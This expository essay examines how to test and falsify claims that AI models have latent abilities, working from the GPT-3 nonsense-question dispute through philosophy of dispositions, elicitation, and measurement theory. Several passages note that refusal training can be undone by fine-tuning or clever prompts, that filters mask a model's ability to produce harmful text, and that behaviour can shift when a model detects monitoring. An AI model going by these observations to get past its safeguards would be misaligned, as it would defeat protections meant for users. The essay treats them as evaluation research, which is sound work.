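# Testing claims about latent AI abilities, and judging them in hindsight

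## What it means to say that an ability is latent

A latent ability is one that an AI system already has but has not shown under any conditions tried so far. People who work with language models, the programs behind chatbots, often claim that a model has such abilities, because its performance on a task can change a great deal with the wording of the request, the settings it runs under and the software around it. When a system fails a test, someone will usually reply that a better request would have brought the ability out. That is sometimes right, but anyone can say it after any failure, so it is fair to ask what the reply commits a person to and whether any result could count against it.

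### The quarrel over GPT-3 and nonsense questions

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to outside testers in mid-2020, is a well-documented early case. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its weights, 175 billion numbers in GPT-3, determine those probabilities. Training on a vast body of text set the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it has an answer. Picking tokens this way is called sampling, and because it involves chance, the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

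In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which consists of five ordinary questions with correct replies. GPT-3 did well on everyday facts, but when Lacker asked nonsense questions, it answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that one sporgles a morgle by using a sporgle. Lacker pointed out that his prompt contained no example of a nonsense question, and that a different prompt could change the behaviour drastically.

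Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote a prompt that got GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions. He began it with a statement that a brilliant AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, then added two examples of nonsense. Asked how many bonks are in a quoit, the model now replied "yo be real", though its weights had not changed. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had spent weeks experimenting with GPT-3, drew the general lesson in a tweet of 17 July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so the failure had been his own.

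In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), Arram Sabeti examined the probabilities behind the model's reply about bonks under the new prompt. The model gave 36% to "yo", which began the rejection, and 17.5% to "A". When Sabeti typed in the "A" himself, the model went on to claim that a quoit has two bonks. At temperature zero only the rejection appears, but at a higher temperature some runs would presumably have answered the question as if it made sense. Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt, with which the model rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

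The model at first wrongly rejected a question about how a hard drive works, and Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. Two sensible "How" examples fixed the problem. He also rewrote the nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar words, and the model rejected six of the eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" (The tally of 36 leaves these eight out.) Part of what the prompt brought out was sensitivity to words that had appeared next to "yo be real".

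The dispute resumed in June 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported a new round of absurd questions in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 had, for instance, given a date for the second time Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless". Rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) with a short prompt like Cammarata's. With this prompt, GPT-3 often distinguished nonsense questions from sensible ones.

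Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would therefore also reject questions that are clear but odd. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, since in everyday speech "yo be real" is a fair reply to a question that nobody could be expected to answer or care about. He therefore added a third permitted reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions beyond the model's knowledge. He gave one example of each kind and tested the model on about 25 questions, all of which he published.

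As Davis had predicted, the model rejected some sensible questions as nonsense, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also replied "I don't know" to easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Of the seven answers it did give, five were right. Davis also tried a subset of the questions with rictic's exact wording. The model rejected the same questions as before, and gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". He concluded that GPT-3 seemed to sort the three categories better than chance, but certainly not reliably, and that the sample was very small.

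This bears on the half of Gwern's maxim that people tend to grant without argument, that a success proves the knowledge is there. It doesn't contradict the half about failures. A model that replied "yo be real" to everything would get every one of Lacker's nonsense questions right. A correct rejection is evidence that a model can recognise nonsense only so far as a model without that ability would have been unlikely to produce it. Testing this requires sensible questions that look strange. Later testers have built this check into their designs. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model running on a consumer device declined or corrected only 30.9% of 110 questions with a false premise, and refused 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Because it refused so few answerable questions, a general habit of refusing cannot explain the 30.9%. The model can tell the two kinds of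 question apart to some extent, but either it mostly does not use this ability or it does not have enough of it.

A defender of GPT-3 could say that Davis had also written a poor prompt. The LessWrong thread has an example of this kind of defence. One commenter put a list of questions to a later version of the model, text-davinci-002, and reported that it dismissed a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Another reran the list with different sampling settings, keeping the best of 20 samples for each question. This time the model answered most of the obscure questions by saying there was no record of the matter, and the commenter concluded that "the capability is there". But in the same rerun, the model dismissed as nonsense the question of whether ten elephants fit in one Tesla, which it had answered correctly in the first run.

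A third commenter raised what is probably the better objection to rictic, that the prompt had changed the task. Hofstadter's questions came without warning, and nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text. Suppose, as the commenter suggested, that a reader initially gives a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and that a warning raises this to 1 in 3. Reaching 80% from the lower figure takes evidence that favours nonsense by about 40,000 to 1. From the higher figure it takes only 8 to 1, which simple cues, such as two words that seldom occur together, might supply. If so, the prompt showed that GPT-3 could sort questions when told to look for nonsense, but not whether it could notice nonsense without warning. These are two different abilities, and the people arguing had not said which one they meant.

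### Performance, ability and elicitation

A system's performance on a given test is distinct from its competence, which is what it is able to do. The distinction comes from the study of people, and Noam Chomsky drew it in linguistics in 1965. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with one student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. They observe that language model researchers apply the distinction almost entirely to cast doubt on successes.

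Sometimes a model shows evidence of the ability where the scorer did not look. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but assigns higher probabilities to the right completions than to the wrong ones. Scoring rules can also hide an ability. In 2026 Arena, which ranks AI models, described BullshitBench, a test of 100 nonsense questions in professional jargon. Three other models judge whether the tested model clearly pushed back. An unsigned critique, *BullshitBench v2*, searched the 3,242 answers that counted as failures for phrases such as "not a real concept", and found them in 194, or 6%. In one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash said that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term and then built a scoring scheme for it. Matching phrases is a crude method and the share is small, so most of the failures are probably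 real. But for those 194 answers, a failing score means only that the judges saw no clear pushback, and the model may still have noticed the nonsense.

Elicitation is the attempt to get a system to show an ability. The easiest way is to reword the prompt, and another is to draw many samples and keep the best. Neither changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, does change them. It is more powerful, but its results are more ambiguous because the training may have created the ability. Testers can also change the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In Lacker's post, GPT-3 wrote a correct line of code to reverse a list, but got the order wrong when he asked it to reverse a particular list of eight numbers directly. A harness that ran the model's code would have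 produced the right list. Whether GPT-3 can reverse lists therefore depends on whether "GPT-3" means the weights alone or the weights plus the harness.

A statement that a model can or cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it says how testers tried to elicit the ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a claim without that information "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which elicitation made more difference on certain tasks than moving from one model version to another. Gwern's caution has become a routine disclaimer. For example, *Structured but Silent* (2026) finds a gap between what researchers can read off a model's internal states and what the model puts into words, but adds that this does not show the models could never express the same content under other prompts or training.

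The same model can seem both to have an ability and to lack it, even on a single problem. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model was asked for a total in dollars, but the problem gave no price. When an irrelevant premise was added, that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that nobody could determine the total. When the added premise was an invented one, that Jones sold each item for three dollars, it multiplied and answered 42. It would be odd to say flatly that this model can or cannot tell when a problem lacks a price. It makes more sense to say under what conditions it does. Philosophers who define abilities by what a thing would do in stated circumstances have tried to make that kind of claim precise.

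### Three claims in similar words

"It can do that, you just have to bring it out" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

Calling an ability latent may mean that the model can already do the task with its current weights. Cammarata's prompt was evidence, strong or weak, for this kind of claim, because he changed only the text in front of the question.

Calling an ability latent may mean that the model could learn the task with more training. That claim is compatible with almost any failure, and even with the model completely lacking the ability today. Some months after Davis's test, another commenter in the LessWrong thread reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's newly released chatbot, needed no special prompt to handle a set of questions that GPT-3 had failed. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, so its success is a reason to think that training can produce the behaviour,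 and only weak evidence about which abilities were already present in GPT-3 in 2020.

Or it may mean that larger models of the same kind will do the task. Much of the argument in 2022 was really about this. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, asked whether "GPT-n" would do all human intellectual work in the limit of large n, and counted Davis and Hofstadter among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders. The usual argument for optimism, as *larger language models may disappoint you* reconstructs it, inferred from one observed step, from GPT-2 to the larger and smarter GPT-3, that the next enlargement should also help. Because that inference rests on a trend across models, GPT-3's success with a clever prompt or its persistent failure at a task is only weak evidence for or against it.

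Nonsense detection has since proved only loosely related to model size. In Arena's figures for 88 combinations of model and settings, the rate of clear pushback ranges from 2% to 91%. Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (weights), reached 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, reached 78%. Arena concludes that developers can train for the behaviour and that scale alone does not produce it. This is plausible, but a comparison between companies cannot isolate the cause, and the scoring problem applies here too. Someone who predicted in 2022 that bigger models would stop accepting nonsense was partly right, but no experiment on GPT-3 could have shown how far the prediction would hold.

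Hofstadter distinguished between GPT-3 and future systems more carefully than some of his critics did. He wrote that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its prose, but allowed that a future combination of networks, with senses and physical action as well as language, might eventually recognise absurd inputs. Later successes by other systems do not contradict what he wrote about GPT-3.

### Dormant abilities and statistical ones

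The word "latent" brings a confusion of its own. In everyday use it means dormant: present and not showing. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) uses it in roughly this way. Three models produced none of what the study calls non-causal solutions under standard prompts, and did produce them in 80 to 87% of trials that asked for them outright. (The second part was exploratory, with 30 trials per model and no plan registered beforehand.)

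To statisticians, by contrast, a latent quantity is one that nobody measures directly and that they infer from things they do measure, as a psychologist infers mathematical ability from exam answers. In the simplest such model, named after Georg Rasch, a test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))). This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty and about 88% when ability exceeds difficulty by 2. Statisticians estimate θ by finding the values that best fit the observed scores.

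The ability that θ represents need not be dormant. Even a model that shows everything it can do on every test has a θ, which is latent only because no one can measure it directly. An ability that never affected the scores also has no effect on the estimate of θ. If GPT-3 fails every nonsense question under Lacker's prompt, the fitted θ will be low, whether the model lacked the ability or got the wrong prompt. A paper that estimates "latent ability" from a table of results has therefore not found a hidden skill. From here on, "latent ability" has its everyday sense.

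### Falsifiability and the questions it raises

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific statement in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it. No observation would contradict "Swans are white unless something makes them otherwise", since whoever holds it can say of any black swan that something made it black. A falsifiable claim can still be true, because the observation that would contradict it may never occur. "With Sabeti's prompt, at temperature zero, GPT-3 will reject the question of how many eyes a foot has" is falsifiable, since a single run could contradict it. "Some prompt would get GPT-3 to recognise nonsense" is an existential claim, a claim that at least one thing of some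 kind exists, and Popper held that no single observation contradicts a claim of that form.

The first question to settle is what, if anything, could refute a claim that an ability is latent. Gwern's maxim suggests that failed attempts never will, yet people do give up on such claims, perhaps with good reason. The second is when such a claim is justified. Once Cammarata's prompt had worked, it was easy to say that the ability had been there all along, but it is much less clear what would have justified saying so the day before. The third is whether qualitative grounds are enough to refute a claim about an ability, or whether a refutation needs numbers. Davis's case against rictic rested on about 25 questions, a prediction he had made in words, and the judgement that GPT-3 was "certainly not reliable", with no threshold for reliability.

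## Defining an ability by what a system would do under stated conditions

To call an ability latent is to claim that a system would do something in conditions nobody has yet set up. People make similar claims about ordinary objects. A wine glass sitting unharmed on a shelf is fragile because it would shatter if knocked, and a dry sugar cube is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. They call the conditions, such as a knock, the stimulus, and the resulting behavior, such as shattering, the manifestation. Abilities can be understood in much the same way, and the problems philosophers ran into with fragility and solubility come up again when people test language models.

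### The match that never touched water

The obvious definition of "soluble" is "whenever anyone puts the thing in water, it dissolves". Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to build the language of science from terms for what people can observe, showed in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) why this definition fails. Write S(x) for "x is soluble", W(x, t) for "x is in water at time t", and D(x, t) for "x dissolves at time t". The definition is then:

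S(x) if and only if, for every time t, W(x, t) → D(x, t).

The arrow is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. The conditional is therefore true whenever the part before the arrow is false. Carnap's example was a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. Nobody ever put it in water and nobody ever will, so the conditional is true at every time, and the definition counts the match as soluble even though wood does not dissolve. The same reasoning implies that a language model that its developers deleted before anyone asked it a question in Finnish was able to answer every question in Finnish and was also certain to get every one wrong.

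Carnap's response was to stop trying to define the word and to lay down a rule for using it, which he called a reduction sentence:

For every x and t, W(x, t) → (S(x) if and only if D(x, t)).

A thing put in water is soluble if it dissolves and insoluble if it doesn't. This rule leaves open whether a thing that is never put in water is soluble. Carnap accepted this and its consequence, that some sentences containing "soluble" cannot be translated into sentences about water and dissolving.

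He also allowed the test for having a property to differ from the test for lacking it, with a separate reduction sentence for each. Gwern's maxim about GPT-3 amounts to keeping only the test for having an ability.

Treating each prompt as a complete test, so that success shows the ability and failure shows its absence, leads to contradictions when prompts give different results. Carnap noticed that one such two-sided rule is only a convention about a word, but that several rules for the same word have factual consequences. If physicists measure an electric current both by how far it swings a magnetic needle and by how much silver it separates from a solution, the two methods have to agree, and an experiment could show that they don't. GPT-3 answered Lacker's nonsense questions under one prompt and rejected another nonsense question under Cammarata's, so two such rules would imply that the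 same weights both had and lacked the ability to recognise nonsense. Anyone who wants to count failures as evidence that an ability is absent has to say which prompts are good enough for that.

Most philosophers concluded that no definition built on the material conditional would work. They turned instead to conditionals about what would happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C held. This gives the right result for the match, which would not have dissolved if someone had put it in water. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the match, so the claim has to rest on what other pieces of wood do in water.

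### Masks, finks and lucky successes

On one analysis of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the 1910s, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. More recent philosophers have instead defined an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, but *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this version has some of the same problems. The best-known counterexamples to such analyses were devised for dispositions, and there are close parallels in language models.

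A mask stops a disposition from showing but doesn't remove it. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it would not break if struck, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it isn't fragile. Harding and Sharadin give an AI example in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Suppose a company runs a model behind a content filter that catches every harmful text before it reaches the user. The model and filter together cannot deliver such a text, but Harding and Sharadin argue that the model alone still has the ability to produce one, and that the filter masks this ability.

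Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, deny that masks refute the simple analysis. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Whether or not they are right about the glass, including the conditions in the description is useful for models. Instead of arguing about whether a filtered model can "really" write malware, people can say that it writes malware when the filter is off and delivers none when the filter is on. This is more informative, and a tester can check both claims.

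Excluding every mask at once with a general proviso doesn't help, because the proviso can make the claim empty. Suppose the claim is "the glass would break if struck, provided nothing interferes". If "interferes" covers whatever might stop the glass from breaking, the claim means only that the glass would break unless it didn't, which is also true of a steel bar. Similarly, "the model would succeed if someone elicited the ability properly" is empty if success is the only sign of proper elicitation.

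A fink changes the disposition at the moment of the test. In C. B. Martin's example, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch it and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. Fine-tuning used to elicit an ability can act as a fink, since it may create the ability.

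David Lewis repaired the definition by requiring that the object have some intrinsic property which, if the object kept it for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. For a language model, the natural candidate is its weights, so the test is what the model would do if someone prompted it without changing the weights. Harding and Sharadin reach much the same result by counting a fine-tuned model as a new model. They add that if very little training is enough to produce an ability, this is indirect evidence that the old model already had it, though how little is enough depends on the limits one sets on help. Lewis's repair doesn't solve the problem of masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break.

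Mellor, in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, returned to reduction sentences to meet the objections to simple conditionals. Martin's wire shows the appeal of this approach. If something touches the wire, then the wire is live if and only if it conducts. This holds even with the device attached, because the wire is live and conducts at that moment. But it implies nothing about whether the wire was live before the touch. Similarly, success after fine-tuning shows that the model has the ability at that point, but leaves open whether it had the ability before.

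Something can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis imagined a man who hates Styrofoam and tears up any Styrofoam dish as soon as he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if struck, though it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model can succeed by luck. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could by chance give any answer a real model gives, but it would be absurd to credit it with the abilities of every language model.

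Asking more questions easily rules out pure chance, but it is harder to rule out that a system succeeds without the ability being tested. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin seems to tell Ming vases from forgeries, but he is actually separating vases in good condition from worn ones, and in his sample the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on deciding whether a conclusion follows from some premises. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, could largely explain its scores. When they wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer, BERT did much worse.

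A general ability differs from the ability to do something on a particular occasion. A good batter can hit home runs even if she cannot hit one off the next pitch. Similarly, if a perfect filter blocks all the harmful text a model writes, the model has a general ability to write such text but lacks the specific ability to deliver it through the filtered service. A system can also have a specific ability without the general one. If an auctioneer shows Kevin only vases whose labels he has memorised, Kevin can sort them all, though he has no general ability to spot a forgery. Likewise, a model that has memorised the answers to a fixed set of questions can answer every question in a job where nobody asks anything else.

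### Success when a model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to handle these cases. They first define the language model, which is what has the ability, as the function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. The model's weights and architecture determine this function. They treat the prompt, the sampling method, any filters, and even the software that splits text into tokens as background conditions. They regard the boundary between the model and its conditions as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays the same in every test may count as part of the model.

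The tester then needs a set of queries and a condition for success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. The same query can be written as different prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

A simple proposal is that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds across the queries under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning have this in mind. Under this proposal, failure with one prompt doesn't rule the ability out, because the model may do better with another, and one lucky success doesn't establish it. But the proposal also counts successes that have nothing to do with the ability. If someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition.

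They therefore add a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing the task. They call the model "trying" when its output is best explained this way, and say that their definition does not depend on whether the word is apt.

Their behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model that has been told to say 57 fails because it keeps saying 57 when the numbers change. An attempt need not be correct, so a model that consistently gave 58 for 23 + 34, and changed its answer only in response to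 relevant changes, could still be trying to add.

The first half of this test is stated too loosely, because it should count only changes to the query that would alter the correct answer. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes the query, but a model that adds correctly should still answer 57.

To evaluate a model, the tester decides in advance what counts as trying, runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeded on the rest. Harding and Sharadin also allow evidence about a model's internal states, since two different abilities might produce the same behaviour under all conditions. On their account, worked examples in the prompt can get a model to try the task, whereas an instruction to reason step by step raises its chance of succeeding when it does try. Cammarata's prompt, on this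 view, may have worked by getting GPT-3 to sort questions instead of playing along with them.

The account deals with coincidence by discarding outputs, but this can also shield a claim from refutation. Davis found that GPT-3 called odd but sensible questions nonsense. Turning a nonsense question into an odd but sensible one is a relevant change, so if the model answers "yo be real" to both, its output fails the test for trying. The tester would then discard what looks like a plain failure, and a defender could argue that GPT-3 had never failed to recognise nonsense because it had been trying to do something else. Harding and Sharadin offer some protection by requiring the test to be fixed beforehand and warning against ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. Testers should also report how many outputs they discarded and, as Davis did, say what they think the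 model was doing instead.

Under the definition, a model has the ability if it would succeed under at least one set of background conditions, but a tester can try only several. If the model fails under all of those, the procedure has the tester conclude that it lacks the ability. The definition doesn't support that conclusion, because the model might succeed under conditions the tester didn't try.

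### A model that refuses

The account is most useful for models that developers have trained to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. A model that used to write abuse on request will then usually decline. Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think that the ability survives. The training changes the model relatively little, a small amount of further fine-tuning undoes it, and cleverly worded prompts get around it. They conclude that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, and doesn't change how well it succeeds when it does try.

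If every success requires an attempt, the chance of success on a request is the chance that the model tries multiplied by its chance of succeeding when it tries. In a hypothetical example, a model that attempts 2% of harmful requests and succeeds at 90% of those has an overall success rate of 1.8%, the same as a model that attempts every request and succeeds at 1.8% of them. A better prompt might bring the first model's rate close to 90%, but it would do little for the second unless it made that model's attempts more likely to succeed.

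But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt ever drew out an attempt. The tester would throw away every output and have no attempts left to judge. It would then be trivially true that the model succeeded on every attempt, just as it is true that the burnt match dissolved every time anyone put it in water, because nobody ever did. Harding and Sharadin recognize this case as a problem. Intuitively, the training has removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would produce the abuse if it tried. They are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little.

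Their remedy, which comes from Mandelkern and colleagues, is to require that an agent have some action practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would typically do the thing in question. For a language model, an action's availability depends on the probability of the outputs that count as performing it. A perfect refuser would then lack the ability, because an attempt is never available to it. This seems right, but it makes ability a matter of degree. Ordinary sampling at a temperature above zero, with no tokens excluded, gives every token some probability, so real refusers try very rarely rather than never, and somebody has to decide how rare attempts can be before the model counts as lacking the ability. The probability can also depend on the tester. For example, Sabeti typed the first word of a bad answer himself, and GPT-3 continued from there.

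Refusal training is also part of the model's weights, whereas a filter is outside the model, like packing around a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a dispute over whether something inside an object can be a fink or a mask. Choi thinks it cannot, so an object with the structure of glass is not fragile if some inner feature would alter that structure as soon as anyone struck it. Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and others disagree. A model that always refuses lacks the ability if Choi is right, but may have it and never show it if his critics are right. No experiment on the model could settle this, because both sides can agree about everything the model would do. A tester can find out whether the model refuses every prompt on a stated list, and whether it complies after a stated amount of further training.

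### Success as a function of the conditions

So far an ability has been something that a model has or lacks, but most abilities come in degrees. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose to measure an ability as a disposition, by finding out how the chance of a behaviour changes with the conditions. They write this as

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of the behaviour v, given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. The tester holds the system fixed and varies π. This is easier with a language model than with a glass. A broken glass is no use for a second test, but a tester can run the same weights again under a different prompt.

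They divide the features of the situation into demands and incentives. Demands, such as the number of digits in a sum, make a task harder. Incentives, such as a moral justification from the user or signs that someone is monitoring the conversation, affect whether the system does the task at all. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands, and what they call a propensity is one that varies with incentives. The distinction resembles the one between succeeding and trying, but it is more practical because testers can control both kinds of feature directly, without first deciding which outputs were attempts.

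They argue that to measure an ability, a tester must say which system is under test and which features are thought to cause success or failure, put those features on a scale before seeing any results, and then vary them systematically. They say the usual benchmark average skips most of this. They compare it to someone without a thermometer who dips eight things into a cup of tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand, finds that five of them react, and announces that the tea is at 62.5. The number is related to temperature, because hotter tea would set off more reactions. But it depends on which eight things were available, and the method offers no way to deal with tea much hotter or colder than any tested so far. They argue that a score of 62.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, used as a measure of mathematical ability, has the same defects.

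Voudouris and colleagues are equally critical of adversarial prompting, in which testers search for a prompt that makes a model do something harmful. They say this produces anecdotes and cannot separate what a model would do across many situations from what it does only under contrived provocation. The complaint is fair if the aim is to measure a tendency, but less fair if the question is whether the model has an ability at all, since one contrived prompt that works already matters when the ability is dangerous enough.

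They acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features make most tasks hard for language models, and that testers should not run some dangerous tasks at all. For these, they suggest varying the demands in harmless tasks of similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. How much to trust the result depends on how similar the tasks are, which is hard to check without running the dangerous one.

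### An example from arithmetic

Addition is simple enough to show what a tester commits to by using the function. Voudouris and colleagues use multi-step arithmetic as a toy example, with the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying as demands. The example below uses invented figures, and its only demand is the number of digits. Suppose a tester gives a model 200 new addition problems for each number of digits, with one fixed prompt, no tools and a temperature of zero.

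| Digits in each number | Correct out of 200 (invented) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 197 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 188 | 94% |
| 6 | 160 | 80% |
| 8 | 100 | 50% |

At eight digits the odds of a correct answer are even, at six digits they are 4 to 1, and at four they are about 16 to 1. Each extra digit roughly halves the odds. If d is the number of digits, a curve that fits these results is

p(d) = 1 / (1 + 2^(d − 8)).

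For ten-digit numbers, which the tester has not yet tried, the curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, which is 40 correct answers out of 200. If the true rate were exactly 20%, about 95% of such runs would have between 29 and 51 correct answers. A run with 100 correct answers, or with none, would contradict the claim that the odds keep halving.

The average over all four lengths is 80.6%. A different model that got 80.6% right at every length would have the same average, but would be expected to do far better than 20% on ten-digit numbers. The average alone gives no reason to prefer either expectation. It supports a prediction only about another batch of problems with the same mix of lengths.

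The number of digits may also be the wrong feature. Suppose the model solved 90% of the eight-digit problems with no carrying and 10% of those with a lot of carrying, and the tester happened to use equal numbers of each. The 50% in the table would then reflect the choice of problems, and the model might score far above 20% on a ten-digit test with no carrying. This is why Voudouris and colleagues want the demands fixed beforehand. If the tester adds carrying to the explanation only after the ten-digit prediction has failed, the new curve needs a new test, because blaming the old test for the failure doesn't show that the curve is right.

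The prompt is also one of the conditions. Saying that a model has a latent ability to add ten-digit numbers therefore means that, with the same weights, it would have a high probability of answering correctly under some conditions nobody has tried. Naming those conditions makes the claim testable. Suppose someone predicts that the model will get at least 90% of ten-digit sums right when told to work column by column, at temperature zero and without tools. A run of 40 correct out of 200 under those conditions would be strong evidence against that prediction. Someone who said only that suitable conditions exist would have made no prediction about that run.

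### The case for latent variables

Voudouris and colleagues extend their criticism to item response theory, a family of statistical models that includes Rasch's and has parameters for a system's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, b. When researchers estimate both from a table of scores alone, a high b means only that many systems got the question wrong. Two questions may have the same b for different reasons, and knowing b doesn't show anyone how to write a third that is equally hard. The estimates can also change when other systems are added to the table, even though a system's ability doesn't depend on which others took the test.

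The last of these objections is weaker than it looks. Only the difference θ − b affects the predictions, so a new group of systems that shifts every ability and every difficulty by the same amount does not affect the predictions. Testers can also fix the difficulties once and then estimate the abilities of later systems one at a time. The objection does hold when different questions are hard for the new systems, because then no single ordering of the questions by difficulty fits all the systems.

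The curve for addition above is a Rasch model, with θ equal to 8 × 0.693 and b equal to d × 0.693 (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). It is the kind of measurement Voudouris and colleagues want because b comes from the number of digits, which anyone can count before the test. The formula is therefore not at fault, and they say themselves that they are criticising the purely data-driven use of these models. They point out that psychologists often use theory to predict which memory tasks will be harder, and an extension called the linear logistic test model allows generalisation to untested items.

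Even without a theory of difficulty, it is worth estimating the ability behind the scores, because any one benchmark may contain wrong answer keys or questions that a model saw in training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that combining many imperfect benchmarks can give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them, as psychologists combine many survey questions to estimate a personality trait. He also found a flaw in the usual methods. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the main factor these methods extract from a table of scores tends to be a proxy for the number of parameters.

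In his own model, a language model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence its benchmark scores, with some allowance for error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than scaling-law methods, which predict performance from size. Those predictions could have failed, so latent-variable estimates do more than redescribe the data. But the predictions cover only how models perform under the leaderboard's prompts and settings.

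## Why the claim that some prompt would work cannot be refuted

People who call an ability latent usually name no conditions, unlike someone who predicts a score on ten-digit sums. They say that some prompt would bring the ability out, without saying which prompt or how to find it. Such a claim can be true and can even be proved, but failed attempts cannot contradict it.

### One success against any number of failures

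Let W(p) stand for "the model does the task when given prompt p". The claim that a working prompt exists and the claim that the model cannot do the task under any prompt are then:

- existential claim: there is a p such that W(p), or ∃p W(p)
- inability claim: for every p, not W(p), or ∀p ¬W(p)

The existential claim, that some prompt would work, is the exact denial of the inability claim, that no prompt would, so one of them is true. If the model does the task with the first prompt testers try, that proves the existential claim and refutes the inability claim. If it fails, the result is consistent with the inability claim but doesn't refute the existential one, because a prompt that nobody has tried may work. This is still true after a million failures.

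Popper described this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He called a statement such as "there are white ravens" strictly existential because it says that something of a certain kind exists, without naming any individual thing or limiting the place or time. No observation can contradict it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future. For the same reason, nobody can verify a strictly universal statement such as "all ravens are black", though one white raven would refute it. Popper pointed out that scientific laws are universal statements that rule things out. The conservation of energy, for instance, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine".

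A claim that a model lacks an ability also rules out any prompt that would elicit it. By Popper's standard, the claim that no prompt will work is therefore testable, whereas the claim that some prompt will work is not, even if it turns out to be true. Gwern's maxim about sampling expresses the same asymmetry.

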